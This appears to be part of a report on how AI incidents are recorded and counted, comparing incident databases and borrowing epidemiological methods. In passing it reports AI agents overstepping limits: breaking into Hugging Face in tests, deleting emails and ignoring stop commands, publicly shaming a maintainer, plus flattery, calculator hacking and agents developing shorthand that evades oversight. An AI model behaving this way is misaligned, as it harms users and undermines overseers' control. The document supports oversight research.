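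If a report is anonymous, investigators cannot ask the sender for the missing half of a transcript. A confidential system, in which only the receiving body knows the sender's name, lets them follow up. It requires more trust from the reporter, so it makes sense to offer both options.

Overlap between the routes also helps to estimate how many failures nobody reports. Suppose companies report 60 incidents, the public reports 40, and 20 appear in both sets. The public therefore reported a third of the incidents known from companies. If it also reported a third of all incidents, the total is about 120. The two sets together contain 80 of these, so about 40 remain unreported. The true number is probably higher, because both companies and the public are more likely to report dramatic incidents than subtle ones.

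CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents. The nearest equivalent in American transport, the National Transportation Safety Board, finds the causes of accidents but has no regulatory powers. Wei and Heim report that the lack of regulatory powers makes companies more willing to take part, as does the information they gain access to. No such agency examined the July break-in. OpenAI engaged two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour, but METR said its review would be brief and would answer specific questions instead of looking for the root cause.

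## What the public incident databases cover and how fast

The laws on reporting AI failures don't require anyone to publish individual reports, so outsiders depend largely on public databases. These record incidents, in which an AI system contributed to harm, and sometimes hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm. Whether a new kind of misalignment would appear in a database depends on its sources and on who decides what to include.

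### Four databases compared

Anyone can submit a news article or other public document to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage, as when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. A robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually doesn't count.

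The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly high-income countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which is almost fully automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini removes the groups that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles.

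AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), which calls itself an independent public-interest initiative, has a wider scope than AIID. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the two databases using data from May 2024. Both accepted submissions from anyone and reviewed them before publication, but AIAAIC also listed controversies, such as OpenAI's use of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, and an episode in which ChatGPT produced gibberish. Entries like the gibberish episode matter for surveillance because a new failure mode may appear before it has harmed anyone.

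The fourth, the Loss of Control Observatory, comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. It collects posts on X (formerly Twitter) in which people share evidence of AI models misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method and first results.

| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC | Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public submissions, mostly news articles | News articles from Event Registry | Public submissions, mostly news coverage | Posts on X with images or links to chats |
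| Definition | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Behaviour that looks misaligned, covert or both |
| Who or what decides | Human editors | Language models | Human reviewers | Language models |
| Size | About 1,800 incidents (November 2026) | About 18,900 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | 905 entries (May 2024) | 698 incidents (October 2025 to March 2026); over 1,600 in 2026 by August |
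| Languages and places | Mostly English, with some translated sources | News from many countries, with a bias towards English | 47% of entries concern only the United States | Posts that match set search terms |
| Duplicates | Editors add later reports to the existing incident | Automatic grouping, weak after four days | Depends on reviewers | Automatic merging within 60 days, plus some checks by hand |
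| Delay | Days to years | One to four days after the first news | Unknown | Minutes after a post, in principle |
| Bulk access | Full download | 100 results at a time | Google Sheet, with harm data only for premium members | Summary figures in the paper |

In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. By mid-November, the newest entry on AIID's home page was number 1828, but the total is slightly lower because editors retire some numbers when they merge records. AIM had grown to about 18,935 incidents and hazards, according to the OECD.

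The OECD's description of its method gives two figures for AIM's average number of new entries a day, 10 and 30. The higher one is probably right. AIM's total was about 17,048 when the OECD's page showed entries up to mid-September, and the difference between that and the November total works out to about 34 new entries a day.

AIM is about ten times the size of AIID, but it doesn't necessarily cover ten times as many failures. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both in August 2024 for harms to workers and found 600 incidents in AIM and 57 in AIID. These counts aren't directly comparable because Ledford relied on AIM's automatic label for incidents affecting workers, but read the AIID entries and excluded harms that were only speculative. Of the 600 AIM incidents, 35% were future threats.

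### Why AIM splits one event into several

AIM's software runs every day and processes events from one to four days earlier. During those four days it adds new articles to the event's existing entry. The OECD chose this period to capture the peak of media coverage, and warns that the software is likely to record later articles as a separate event.

News about a failure often comes out over months. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, OpenAI later admitted that its model was responsible, and California then filed a lawsuit. These events were more than four days apart, so AIM could have recorded one break-in as three incidents.

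A second step is supposed to prevent this. Before creating an entry, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with one of them. But a summary of a lawsuit may have little in common with a summary of the original attack.

A larger database can yield fewer separate cases, as Mengesha and colleagues found when they looked for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or had failed to discourage them. AIM, the larger database, contained 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. AIID had 12 matching entries, six of which described individual cases. These numbers are small, and the researchers had filtered the AIM entries by type of system and harm beforehand.

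Splitting one failure into several records does little harm to early warning, since a person who sees the same failure twice loses only a few minutes. It harms counting much more, because a failure that stays in the news for a year can look like an outbreak.

AIM's counts also depend on the models that classify the news. The OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024, and has been relabelling earlier entries with the new method to make the two periods comparable. Zurich's microbiologists took the same precaution when they applied old breakpoints to new isolates.

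### From harm to database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident has to pass before it appears in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The database then has to capture the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope.

A coding agent might delete a folder called "old_results" without permission. Its user may not look for the folder for months, and may then assume that a colleague deleted it. By that time the transcript may be gone. A user who still has it will probably complain to the software company, which has no duty to tell anyone. The incident reaches a database only if a journalist or contributor comes across the story, and an editor may still decide that losing a folder is too minor to count as harm.

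The table follows 10,000 such deletions. All the percentages are invented.

| Filter | Share that passes | Deletions left |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices the loss | 50% | 5,000 |
| The user attributes it to the agent | 60% | 3,000 |
| A transcript or other record survives | 40% | 1,200 |
| The user discloses it publicly | 5% | 60 |
| The database captures the report | 10% | 6 |
| The case fits the database's scope | 50% | 3 |

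Only 3 of the 10,000 deletions become entries. Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of entries, even though the agents are no more dangerous. A database can capture more reports, but in this example most deletions drop out before that stage.

Some failures are much less likely than others to pass these filters. If a chatbot in the United States writes something shocking and the conversation spreads on social media, the case will very probably reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language. Such a model may penalise people from certain postcodes for years without anyone naming the pattern. Calculator hacking would usually not pass the first filter, because users could hardly notice it.

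AIID depends on a small number of people to submit incidents. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most contributors had submitted only one report, and that the most active were current or former editors.

One editor's interest in a topic can change AIID's incident counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of fake videos during Kosovo's election led an editor to search older local news. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that AIID added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Atherton counted 108 new incidents in the three months to January 2026, and the increase to 148 also partly reflects how much older material the editors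 worked through.

The last filter, scope, matters most for detecting new kinds of misalignment. AIID's editors usually wouldn't accept a chatbot's wrong answer as an incident if nobody relied on it, but they can record it as an "issue", meaning an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this category because a backlog of such reports had built up. The backlog included research showing that small changes to street signs could fool machine-learning systems. Issues are searchable but aren't counted as incidents.

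AIM lists plausible future harms as hazards. In September 2026 it listed a study by the company Emergence in which simulated AI agents developed a shorthand that made them harder to oversee. Nobody had been harmed, so AIID's rules would probably classify this as an issue. Mengesha and colleagues treat AIM's many entries about general patterns and potential weaknesses as noise. They are noise when counting incidents, but they may be the most useful part of the database for finding failure modes that have not yet done damage.

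### How long an entry takes

The delay between an incident and its database entry has two parts, from the event to the first public report and from that report to the entry. The *Apps and Summaries* page of the AI Incident Database (AIID) charts only the first part. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* also measures the first part. The mean was 170 days for 75 self-driving incidents in AIID between 2014 and 2025, and the median was one day for deepfakes (fake images, video or audio made with AI) after 2021.

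The 170-day figure is a mean and the one-day figure for deepfakes is a median, so they don't show that deepfakes come to light 170 times faster. If the press reported nine incidents after one day and a tenth after 1,691 days, that one set would have a mean delay of 170 days and a median of one day.

The paper's statistical model suggests that the median delay is a fairer figure for self-driving incidents than the mean. The model describes the delays with two parameters, 2.84 and 2.59, which appear to belong to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the delays follow a bell curve. If so, the median is e^2.84, or about 17 days. Most self-driving incidents would then become public within weeks, and a few very late reports would account for the high mean. Deepfake incidents would still become public sooner, but by a much smaller margin than the published figures suggest.

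Even the one-day figure may be too low. According to Atherton and McGregor, AIID's editors use the date of the event if they can establish it. Otherwise they use the date when harm first occurred, then the date of a legal filing or first report, and, as a last resort, the publication date. When an editor uses the date of the first report, the recorded delay is zero, however long the real delay was. This probably happens often with deepfake scams, since victims rarely know when a fake video first appeared.

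The second part of the delay, from report to entry, varies widely. A self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026, and AIID's home page listed the city's notice under 14 November. The page gave the same date to a Taiwanese news story from 2 September about a voice-cloning scam that had begun in 2022. Between May and July 2026, the editors added a wrongful arrest from June 2021 that allegedly involved facial recognition.

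AIID can also take months to add cases of possible misalignment. On 23 February 2026, an AI agent running on OpenClaw software reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment and ignored commands to stop. In March, an internal agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it. AIID added neither incident before May, so the first took at least nine weeks and the second at least six.

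AIM is much faster once a story is in the news, because its software doesn't need a contributor or an editor. But it can't list a failure before the press covers it. If a newspaper discovers a failure six months after it began, the detection lag is more than six months even if AIM lists the failure within days.

### A test against mandatory collision reports

To find out how well a database reflects what happens, researchers need a more complete record of the same events. California has one for self-driving cars. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days or face penalties.

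*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these reports with AIID month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID recorded zero to four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, so AIID's count explains about 1.5% of the month-to-month variation in collisions (0.123 squared).

Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. When the researchers shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the best correlation was 0.199, with AIID two months behind, which was too weak to rule out chance. They also used the same rules to assign a phase, such as "rapid expansion", to each month in both series. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062).

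The test is somewhat unfair to AIID because California's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, and the AIID data appear to include crashes outside the state and crashes involving Teslas supervised by a driver. The paper also says the comparison covers 85 months, but its stated dates are only 74 months apart, so the exact figures deserve some caution. This is unlikely to change the main result, which is that AIID's monthly counts are a poor guide to how many self-driving collisions happen.

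The researchers learned more from reading individual entries than from the counts. The entries allowed them to identify when Waymo began testing in California, when its competitor Cruise expanded there and when Cruise withdrew. This is encouraging for finding new failure modes, which depends on someone understanding a few cases well. Chatbot and agent failures have no mandatory public record that could be used to repeat the test.

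### Collecting transcripts from X

The Observatory uses posts on X instead of press reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a shared chat, and contained either an expression of shock or fear or a word associated with deception or misalignment. They collected 3.39 million posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

A cheap language model discarded about 95% of these, leaving 183,420 posts that might show misbehaviour. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the transcripts, including those in screenshots, and scored each post on a scale up to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and a mundane explanation had to be less plausible. 895 posts scored 5 or higher. Many described the same event, so the researchers merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents.

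Most of the incidents were fairly minor or had only partial evidence, and 516 of the 698 scored 5. The only one to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library. After the maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming the maintainer. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not include anything like this.

Between the first and last months, the number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. A steady rate of false alarms is therefore unlikely to explain the increase. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month had been false, the same error rate would have produced only about 111 in the last month. More use of agents, or more interest in catching them misbehaving, could still have contributed to the rise.

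It is harder to say how many of the 698 are real. The researchers tested the judge on 52 posts. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.77 against the consensus of two experts, compared with 0.70 between the experts themselves. That is a good result, but 52 posts are far too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. If the judge wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 reports would be false.

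Posts can also mislead in ways that a judge can't detect, because screenshots are easy to fake and users can leave out the instructions that provoked a behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the judge to mark down jokes, promotional posts and cases with unclear context. They compare the result to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients can report suspected side effects of medicines. No one can verify every Yellow Card report either, but a cluster of similar reports can justify an investigation.

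The Observatory recorded more than 1,600 incidents between the start of 2026 and August, according to Eastern Eye (2026). That is a little over 200 a month, fewer than the 319 recorded in the month to mid-March. Unless the Observatory changed its criteria, the steep winter rise did not continue.

Most people who posted this year's cases were software developers using AI in their work. They are well placed to notice failures because they watch agents closely and know what a command does. But a failure that mainly affects pensioners or schoolchildren is unlikely to appear in this sample. The Observatory says its figures are probably too low, since someone has to notice an incident, recognise its significance and post about it.

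### Estimating what the databases miss

The overlap between two databases can help to estimate how many incidents are missing from both, just as the overlap between companies' and the public's reports can. Epidemiologists call this method capture-recapture, because it comes from counting wild animals. The formula is

estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both.

If database A contains 60 incidents, database B contains 80, and 40 appear in both, the estimated total is 120. The two databases together contain 100 different incidents, so about 20 would be missing from both.

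This works only if being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. AIID and AIM both depend heavily on the news, so the condition fails. Suppose the true total is 240 incidents, but newspapers covered only 120 of them. If A and B independently include half (60) and two thirds (80) of the covered incidents, the expected overlap is 40. The formula then gives 120, which is the number that made the news and only half the true total.

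| | Both databases use the same news | Unrelated sources |
|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 240 | 240 |
| Incidents in A | 60 | 60 |
| Incidents in B | 80 | 80 |
| Expected overlap | 40 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 120 | 240 |

Some lists are even more closely connected. AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in AIID as of May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene. MIT's tracker uses language models to classify reports from AIID (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Anyone who treated the tracker as an independent list would find a nearly perfect overlap with AIID and conclude that almost no incidents were missing.

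Duplicates cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If B's 80 entries described only 60 separate incidents, the correct estimate would be 60 × 60 / 40 = 90 instead of 120. Analysts would therefore have to remove duplicates from AIM's data before comparing it with other databases, which is tedious because each download is limited to 100 results.

The Observatory would be a better second list than AIM because its cases come from users' posts. The two sources are still connected, since journalists look for stories on X and a dramatic case is more likely to reach both. The estimate would probably still be too low, but by less than with AIM.

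### Where a new kind of misalignment would appear first

A new failure that users can see will most likely appear first in the Observatory's data. A post can be included within minutes, even if nobody was harmed, and the evidence is a transcript that other researchers can examine. The search terms include general expressions of alarm, so a post doesn't have to use the vocabulary of known failures. The judge also gives each post a separate score for "unknown unknowns", which is the closest any of the four comes to a deliberate search for new failure modes.

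AIM would probably be the first database to record a failure that has no public transcript. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were working in OpenAI's closed tests, so no user could have posted a screenshot of them. The earliest public sign was Hugging Face's announcement, five days after the break-in. AIM is built to pick up news coverage of such announcements within days.

AIID is slower, but its entries are easier to trust because editors check that each one describes a specific event and collect the reports about it in one place. The entries seldom contain what a developer needs to find the cause. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had a public response from the company responsible. In Incident 1828, from late October 2026, AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of the research organisation Epoch AI during another company's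 safety tests. Epoch AI did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved, so their developers could not tell from its report that they had something to fix.

AIID's "variant" label could help to identify new failure modes. Editors can mark an incident as a variant of an earlier one if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms, so an incident that is not a variant is a candidate for a new kind of failure. If the editors applied the label consistently and regularly published the incidents without it, safety researchers would have a short list to check. At present they have to look for misalignment among scams, fake citations and car crashes, and AIM adds about 30 entries a day.

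It is unclear how quickly AIAAIC records failures. None of the studies compared when the same failure appeared in different databases, so the ranking here is inferred from how each one works. Researchers could compare them directly without much difficulty by taking failures with well-documented dates, such as the flattering GPT-4o update, and looking up the first entry for each in every database. They should include some failures that only the developer discovered, such as calculator hacking, to find out how often failures are missing from every database.

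## Telling rising danger from rising use and attention

A database may record more AI incidents because AI causes harm more often each time people use it, because people use it more, or because they report a larger share of the harm. The count combines all three:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harm recorded.

Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred, such as the number of conversations or miles driven. The table gives invented figures for coding agents that delete files without permission, and shows four ways the number of recorded cases could double.

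| | Agent sessions | Deletions per 1,000 sessions | Share recorded | Recorded deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| More harm per use | 1 million | 2 | 10% | 200 |
| More use | 2 million | 1 | 10% | 200 |
| More reporting | 1 million | 1 | 20% | 200 |
| Safer agents, much more use | 4 million | 0.5 | 10% | 200 |

A developer should withdraw an update that has made agents more harmful. In the last row, though, withdrawing the update would bring back agents that delete files twice as often as the updated ones.

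*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, predicts that AIID will receive more reports when AI attracts public attention, and fewer as AI becomes routine and single failures stop being news. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, but does not measure either.

### How epidemiologists separate the causes

An exercise in CDC's *Lesson 5*, a training text on surveillance, describes a state that normally has one to three cases of tuberculosis a year and then has 17 in three months. A newspaper has written about one of the first patients. The disease may be spreading, or the article may have prompted more people to get tested. Other possible causes of a false rise include a new laboratory test, a larger population, duplicate reports and a batch of old reports arriving at once. Health officials usually treat an apparent rise as real until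 someone proves otherwise, because their first duty is to protect the public. An AI developer could likewise start limiting the damage while its analysts look for the cause.

To account for exposure, epidemiologists divide the number of cases by the number of people or events at risk. For surgical wound infections, this denominator is the number of operations. For unauthorised file deletions by AI agents, it would be the number of sessions in which an agent could delete files. If a developer divided by all conversations instead, growth in casual chat would make its agents look safer.

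For antibiotic resistance, the usual denominator is the number of isolates tested. If hospitals test twice as many similar patients, they find about twice as many resistant and susceptible isolates, so the resistant share stays the same. *Staphylococcus aureus bloodstream infections* found that the number of these infections rose by 57% from 2005 to 2018 in European laboratories that reported consistently. But hospitals were also testing more blood samples, and adjusting for this cut the average growth from 3.5% to 1.0% a year. Infections with the resistant form, MRSA, fell by 31%, and their share of the total fell from 23.5% to 10.4%.

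A share can mislead too, because it also depends on the number of susceptible infections, which rose by 84%. If that number had stayed constant, the MRSA share would have fallen only to about 17.5%. Health authorities therefore need the counts as well as the share.

Comparisons over time also require the same sites and definitions throughout. Among all European laboratories, including those that joined or left, the MRSA share fell from 24.4% to 14.1%, a smaller drop than among laboratories that reported continuously. In the United States, reported AIDS cases jumped in 1993 because the case definition changed. Switching to a new AI judge can similarly make misalignment appear to rise.

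The latest figures are usually too low because some reports have yet to arrive. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, describe a simple correction. They use past data to work out what share of cases is normally reported within a given time. If four cases have been reported for a certain day, and 40% are normally reported by this point, they estimate a final count of 4/0.4 = 10. They measure the method's typical error by applying it to earlier dates whose later counts they know.

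This correction assumes that reporting delays stay the same. Suppose ten AI incidents occur in a month, but because of unusual press attention, eight become known immediately instead of the normal four. The correction would then estimate that 20 incidents had occurred. It also cannot add incidents that nobody ever reports.

### Asking a question that has a denominator

The framework that Mengesha and colleagues proposed in 2026 applies these ideas to AI incidents. The analyst begins with a question in four parts, abbreviated as SORT:

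- **Subject:** among whom?
- **Opportunity:** exposed to what?
- **Risk event:** how many events?
- **Timeframe:** in what period?

The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two successive periods. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, which rises only if harm grows faster than exposure.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating: investigate urgently and consider regulation | Concentrating: protect the people still affected |
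| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating: keep watching in case safeguards fail | Receding: continue what seems to work |

A fifth outcome, "unclassifiable", applies when analysts cannot tell from the data which way one of the trends is going. Under the framework, analysts should use direct measurements if they exist, then combinations of partial sources, then experts' estimates. They should give no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

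Comparing two periods removes any bias that stays constant. A database that captures 5% of incidents in both years still shows the right trend, but if its share rises from 5% to 10%, an unchanged number of incidents will appear to have doubled.

The framework works well for self-driving cars, because American companies must report certain crashes to a federal agency. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so reported crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Mengesha and colleagues had to extrapolate the 2025 mileage from Waymo's published figures, using the average of two estimates of its share of all self-driving miles, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 or 7.5 per million miles, still lower than in 2024.

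AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies were not classified. The relevant measure of exposure is the number of attempted attacks, and nobody has a record of all the attempts that failed.

### The estimate for chatbots and self-harm

Their main example concerns conversations in which people in the United States seek a chatbot's support about suicide or self-harm. The question is in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and in 2025.

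Incident databases could not distinguish rising danger from rising use and attention. The matching entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) described two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries about general patterns. One of them was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so the company's disclosure itself made the problem appear to grow sharply.

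Mengesha and colleagues instead built an estimate from several sources:

1. They took the published numbers of weekly ChatGPT users and assumed that 18% were in the United States. They then scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of users had a relevant conversation each week, a figure from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
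3. They assumed that 60% of these contained a bad response until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model.

The result was 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while relevant conversations tripled, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%, about 0.55 of its earlier level. The paper gives this ratio as 3/1.7, but it should be 1.7/3.

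The 33% is simply an average of the three assumed rates, weighted by use. If the number of users grew steadily, about 44% of the year's relevant conversations took place before August, 20% in August and September, and 36% later:

0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8% ≈ 33%.

The fall therefore comes entirely from the assumed improvement in ChatGPT. Errors in the number of users largely cancel out, because the same number is used to estimate both harm and exposure.

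Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. They simulated many combinations of errors, assuming that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They report a 58.6% probability that the trend is mitigating, 31.6% that it is unclassifiable and 9.8% that it is escalating.

The method partly explains why the figure for unclassifiable is high. With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of simulations and rises in about 14%. The method treats roughly the difference, 68%, as the total probability of any classification and counts the remaining 32% or so as unclassifiable. The simulation also varies harm and exposure independently, although harm was calculated from exposure. The percentages are better read as a rough indication of uncertainty than as measured probabilities.

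A bigger problem is the heavy reliance on one company's figures. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to provoke bad responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The true number of bad responses is therefore probably far below 4 million.

The direction of the trend is more believable than the numbers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of the model on two sets of difficult prompts about self-harm. Unsafe responses fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on one set and from 19.5% to 11.0% on the other. OpenAI also estimated that responses in real traffic that violated its standards for conversations about self-harm fell by 65%. This fits the assumed fall from 20% to 8%.

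The larger assumed fall, from 60% to 20%, has less support. Together, the two assumed falls imply that the October model gave 87% fewer bad responses than the older GPT-4o, but clinicians who compared the two models on difficult conversations found only 52% fewer. If the rate had dropped by 52% in August and then stayed there, the average for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%. With the same uncertainty settings, "unclassifiable" would then be the most likely outcome, with a probability of just over 50%.

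Other chatbots may also have improved less than ChatGPT. By May 2026 Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini. Services built around fictional characters often agree with users instead of challenging them, and they are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. If a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 took place on services that still failed 60% of the time, the overall failure rate would be 42%.

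Sudden changes are also hard to see in yearly averages. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering lasted about five days, so even a severe effect on these conversations would barely have changed the figure for 2025.

### Six phases borrowed from epidemics

Health authorities often describe an epidemic by its phase because they have to act before they have exact numbers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes six phases for a type of AI incident, including "endemic", when the harm persists at a fairly steady level, and "mitigated", when countermeasures are visibly containing it.

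| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, though cases may exist |
| Rare occurrence | Isolated cases appear |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents stay common relative to use |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but are less frequent or less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild |

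The paper assigns a phase by correcting incident counts for late reports, exposure and media attention, then looking for lasting changes in the corrected counts. It tests this method on 296 deepfake incidents that AIID recorded between March 2017 and September 2025.

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated use from GitHub stars. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a star is a bookmark that shows interest in a project. The researchers added up the stars of eight deepfake tools and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, since old tools fall out of use. They estimated media attention from the number of Google searches for "deepfake".

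The researchers then used a statistical model to predict the number of incidents each month from the stars, the searches and a general trend over time. An algorithm identified lasting changes in the gap between the predicted and actual numbers. The main change came in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. AIID recorded 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before that change and 6.5 a month after it. The paper calls the later period endemic and unmitigated.

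The data clearly show a lasting increase in reported deepfake incidents, but its date and phase are much less certain. The estimated date moved to February 2022 when the researchers halved the weight of stars every 6 or 12 months, and to September 2021 when they reran the analysis with the original 24 months. When they divided the data into more periods, the risk first rose clearly above average in January 2023. The period after March 2022 counts as mitigated under the original six-phase rules, but the paper calls it unmitigated because no intervention has been shown to reduce the risk.

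GitHub stars are also a poor measure of use. People can make deepfakes with a commercial app without having a GitHub account, and programmers may star a tool they never run. The version with more periods classes February to September 2025 as "rare, mitigated", even though those months had 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. Stars had grown so much that the incidents looked few by comparison, so the label is unsuitable for planning help for victims.

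Adjusting for media attention was also inconclusive. A typical rise in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was so imprecise that the association could be due to chance.

### Why experts have to set the phase

The paper concludes that this model and similar ones are inadequate for judging risk. Its test against California's collision reports supports this conclusion, because the phases derived from AIID matched those derived from the official data hardly better than chance. The paper recommends that panels of experts declare the phase, using the models as one source of evidence.

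Experts can judge whether a denominator makes sense and whether anyone can act. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests within nine days. No company could suspend deepfake tools in the same way, because people had already copied them thousands of times.

Experts can also spot results that rest on too little data. The paper reports that deepfake risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. But it compared three months on either side of the change, when AIID recorded about 0.3 incidents a month, so each three-month period probably contained only about one incident.

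There is still little evidence that a panel would do better. The researchers showed that a person reading AIID's entries could identify the main changes in self-driving tests, but they did the reading themselves and already had the state's data. A fairer test would give independent experts only the incident records, then compare the phases they identify with the official figures.

A panel's declaration can also attract attention and so increase reporting. Early in 2026, a post on AIID's blog said that deepfake-enabled fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline described this as a study's finding. Analysts who use counts of reports made after such a declaration would have to allow for its effect.

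### What neither scheme can find

Both schemes track harms that someone has already named, and even "no evidenced occurrence" describes a harm that someone has thought to look for. SORT needs a risk event to count, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it will not identify new ways harm arises. The six-phase scheme relies on a language model to sort incidents into existing categories, so a new kind of failure may be misclassified as an old one.

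This is a serious limitation for early warning, but investigating a new failure does not always require a denominator. The CDC notes that a single case of botulism is often enough to start an investigation. If an agent secretly disables its monitoring, the developer should likewise investigate without waiting to calculate a rate. The schemes become useful once people have described the failure and need to know whether it is growing and whether a fix has worked.

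### The usage figures developers would have to publish

Outsiders can rarely calculate a rate for AI because developers publish so little about use. The following figures would fill most of the gap.

| Figure | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|
| Monthly conversations and agent sessions, by model version and country | To tell growth in use from the effect of an update |
| Sessions in which a particular harm was possible, such as those with permission to delete files | To use the right denominator |
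| Conversations on sensitive subjects, by users' broad age group | To see whether an average hides harm to teenagers |
| Share of bad responses in a random sample of those conversations | To measure real use instead of difficult tests |
| Number of transcripts checked, with the versions of the judge and case definition | To tell more failures from a more thorough search |

The last row would keep a company from looking worse just because it searches harder. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies this bias in the misuse figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

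All these figures are totals, so publishing them would reveal little about any one user if developers left out very small groups. Developers may not want competitors to see how much people use each product, but they could round the numbers or give the details only to a regulator or auditor.

OpenAI has published part of this information for self-harm. It gave the share of weekly users who have conversations about it and the percentage by which bad responses fell in real traffic, but not the rate of bad responses before or after the drop. With those rates, Mengesha and colleagues would not have needed to use error rates from difficult tests, at least for ChatGPT.
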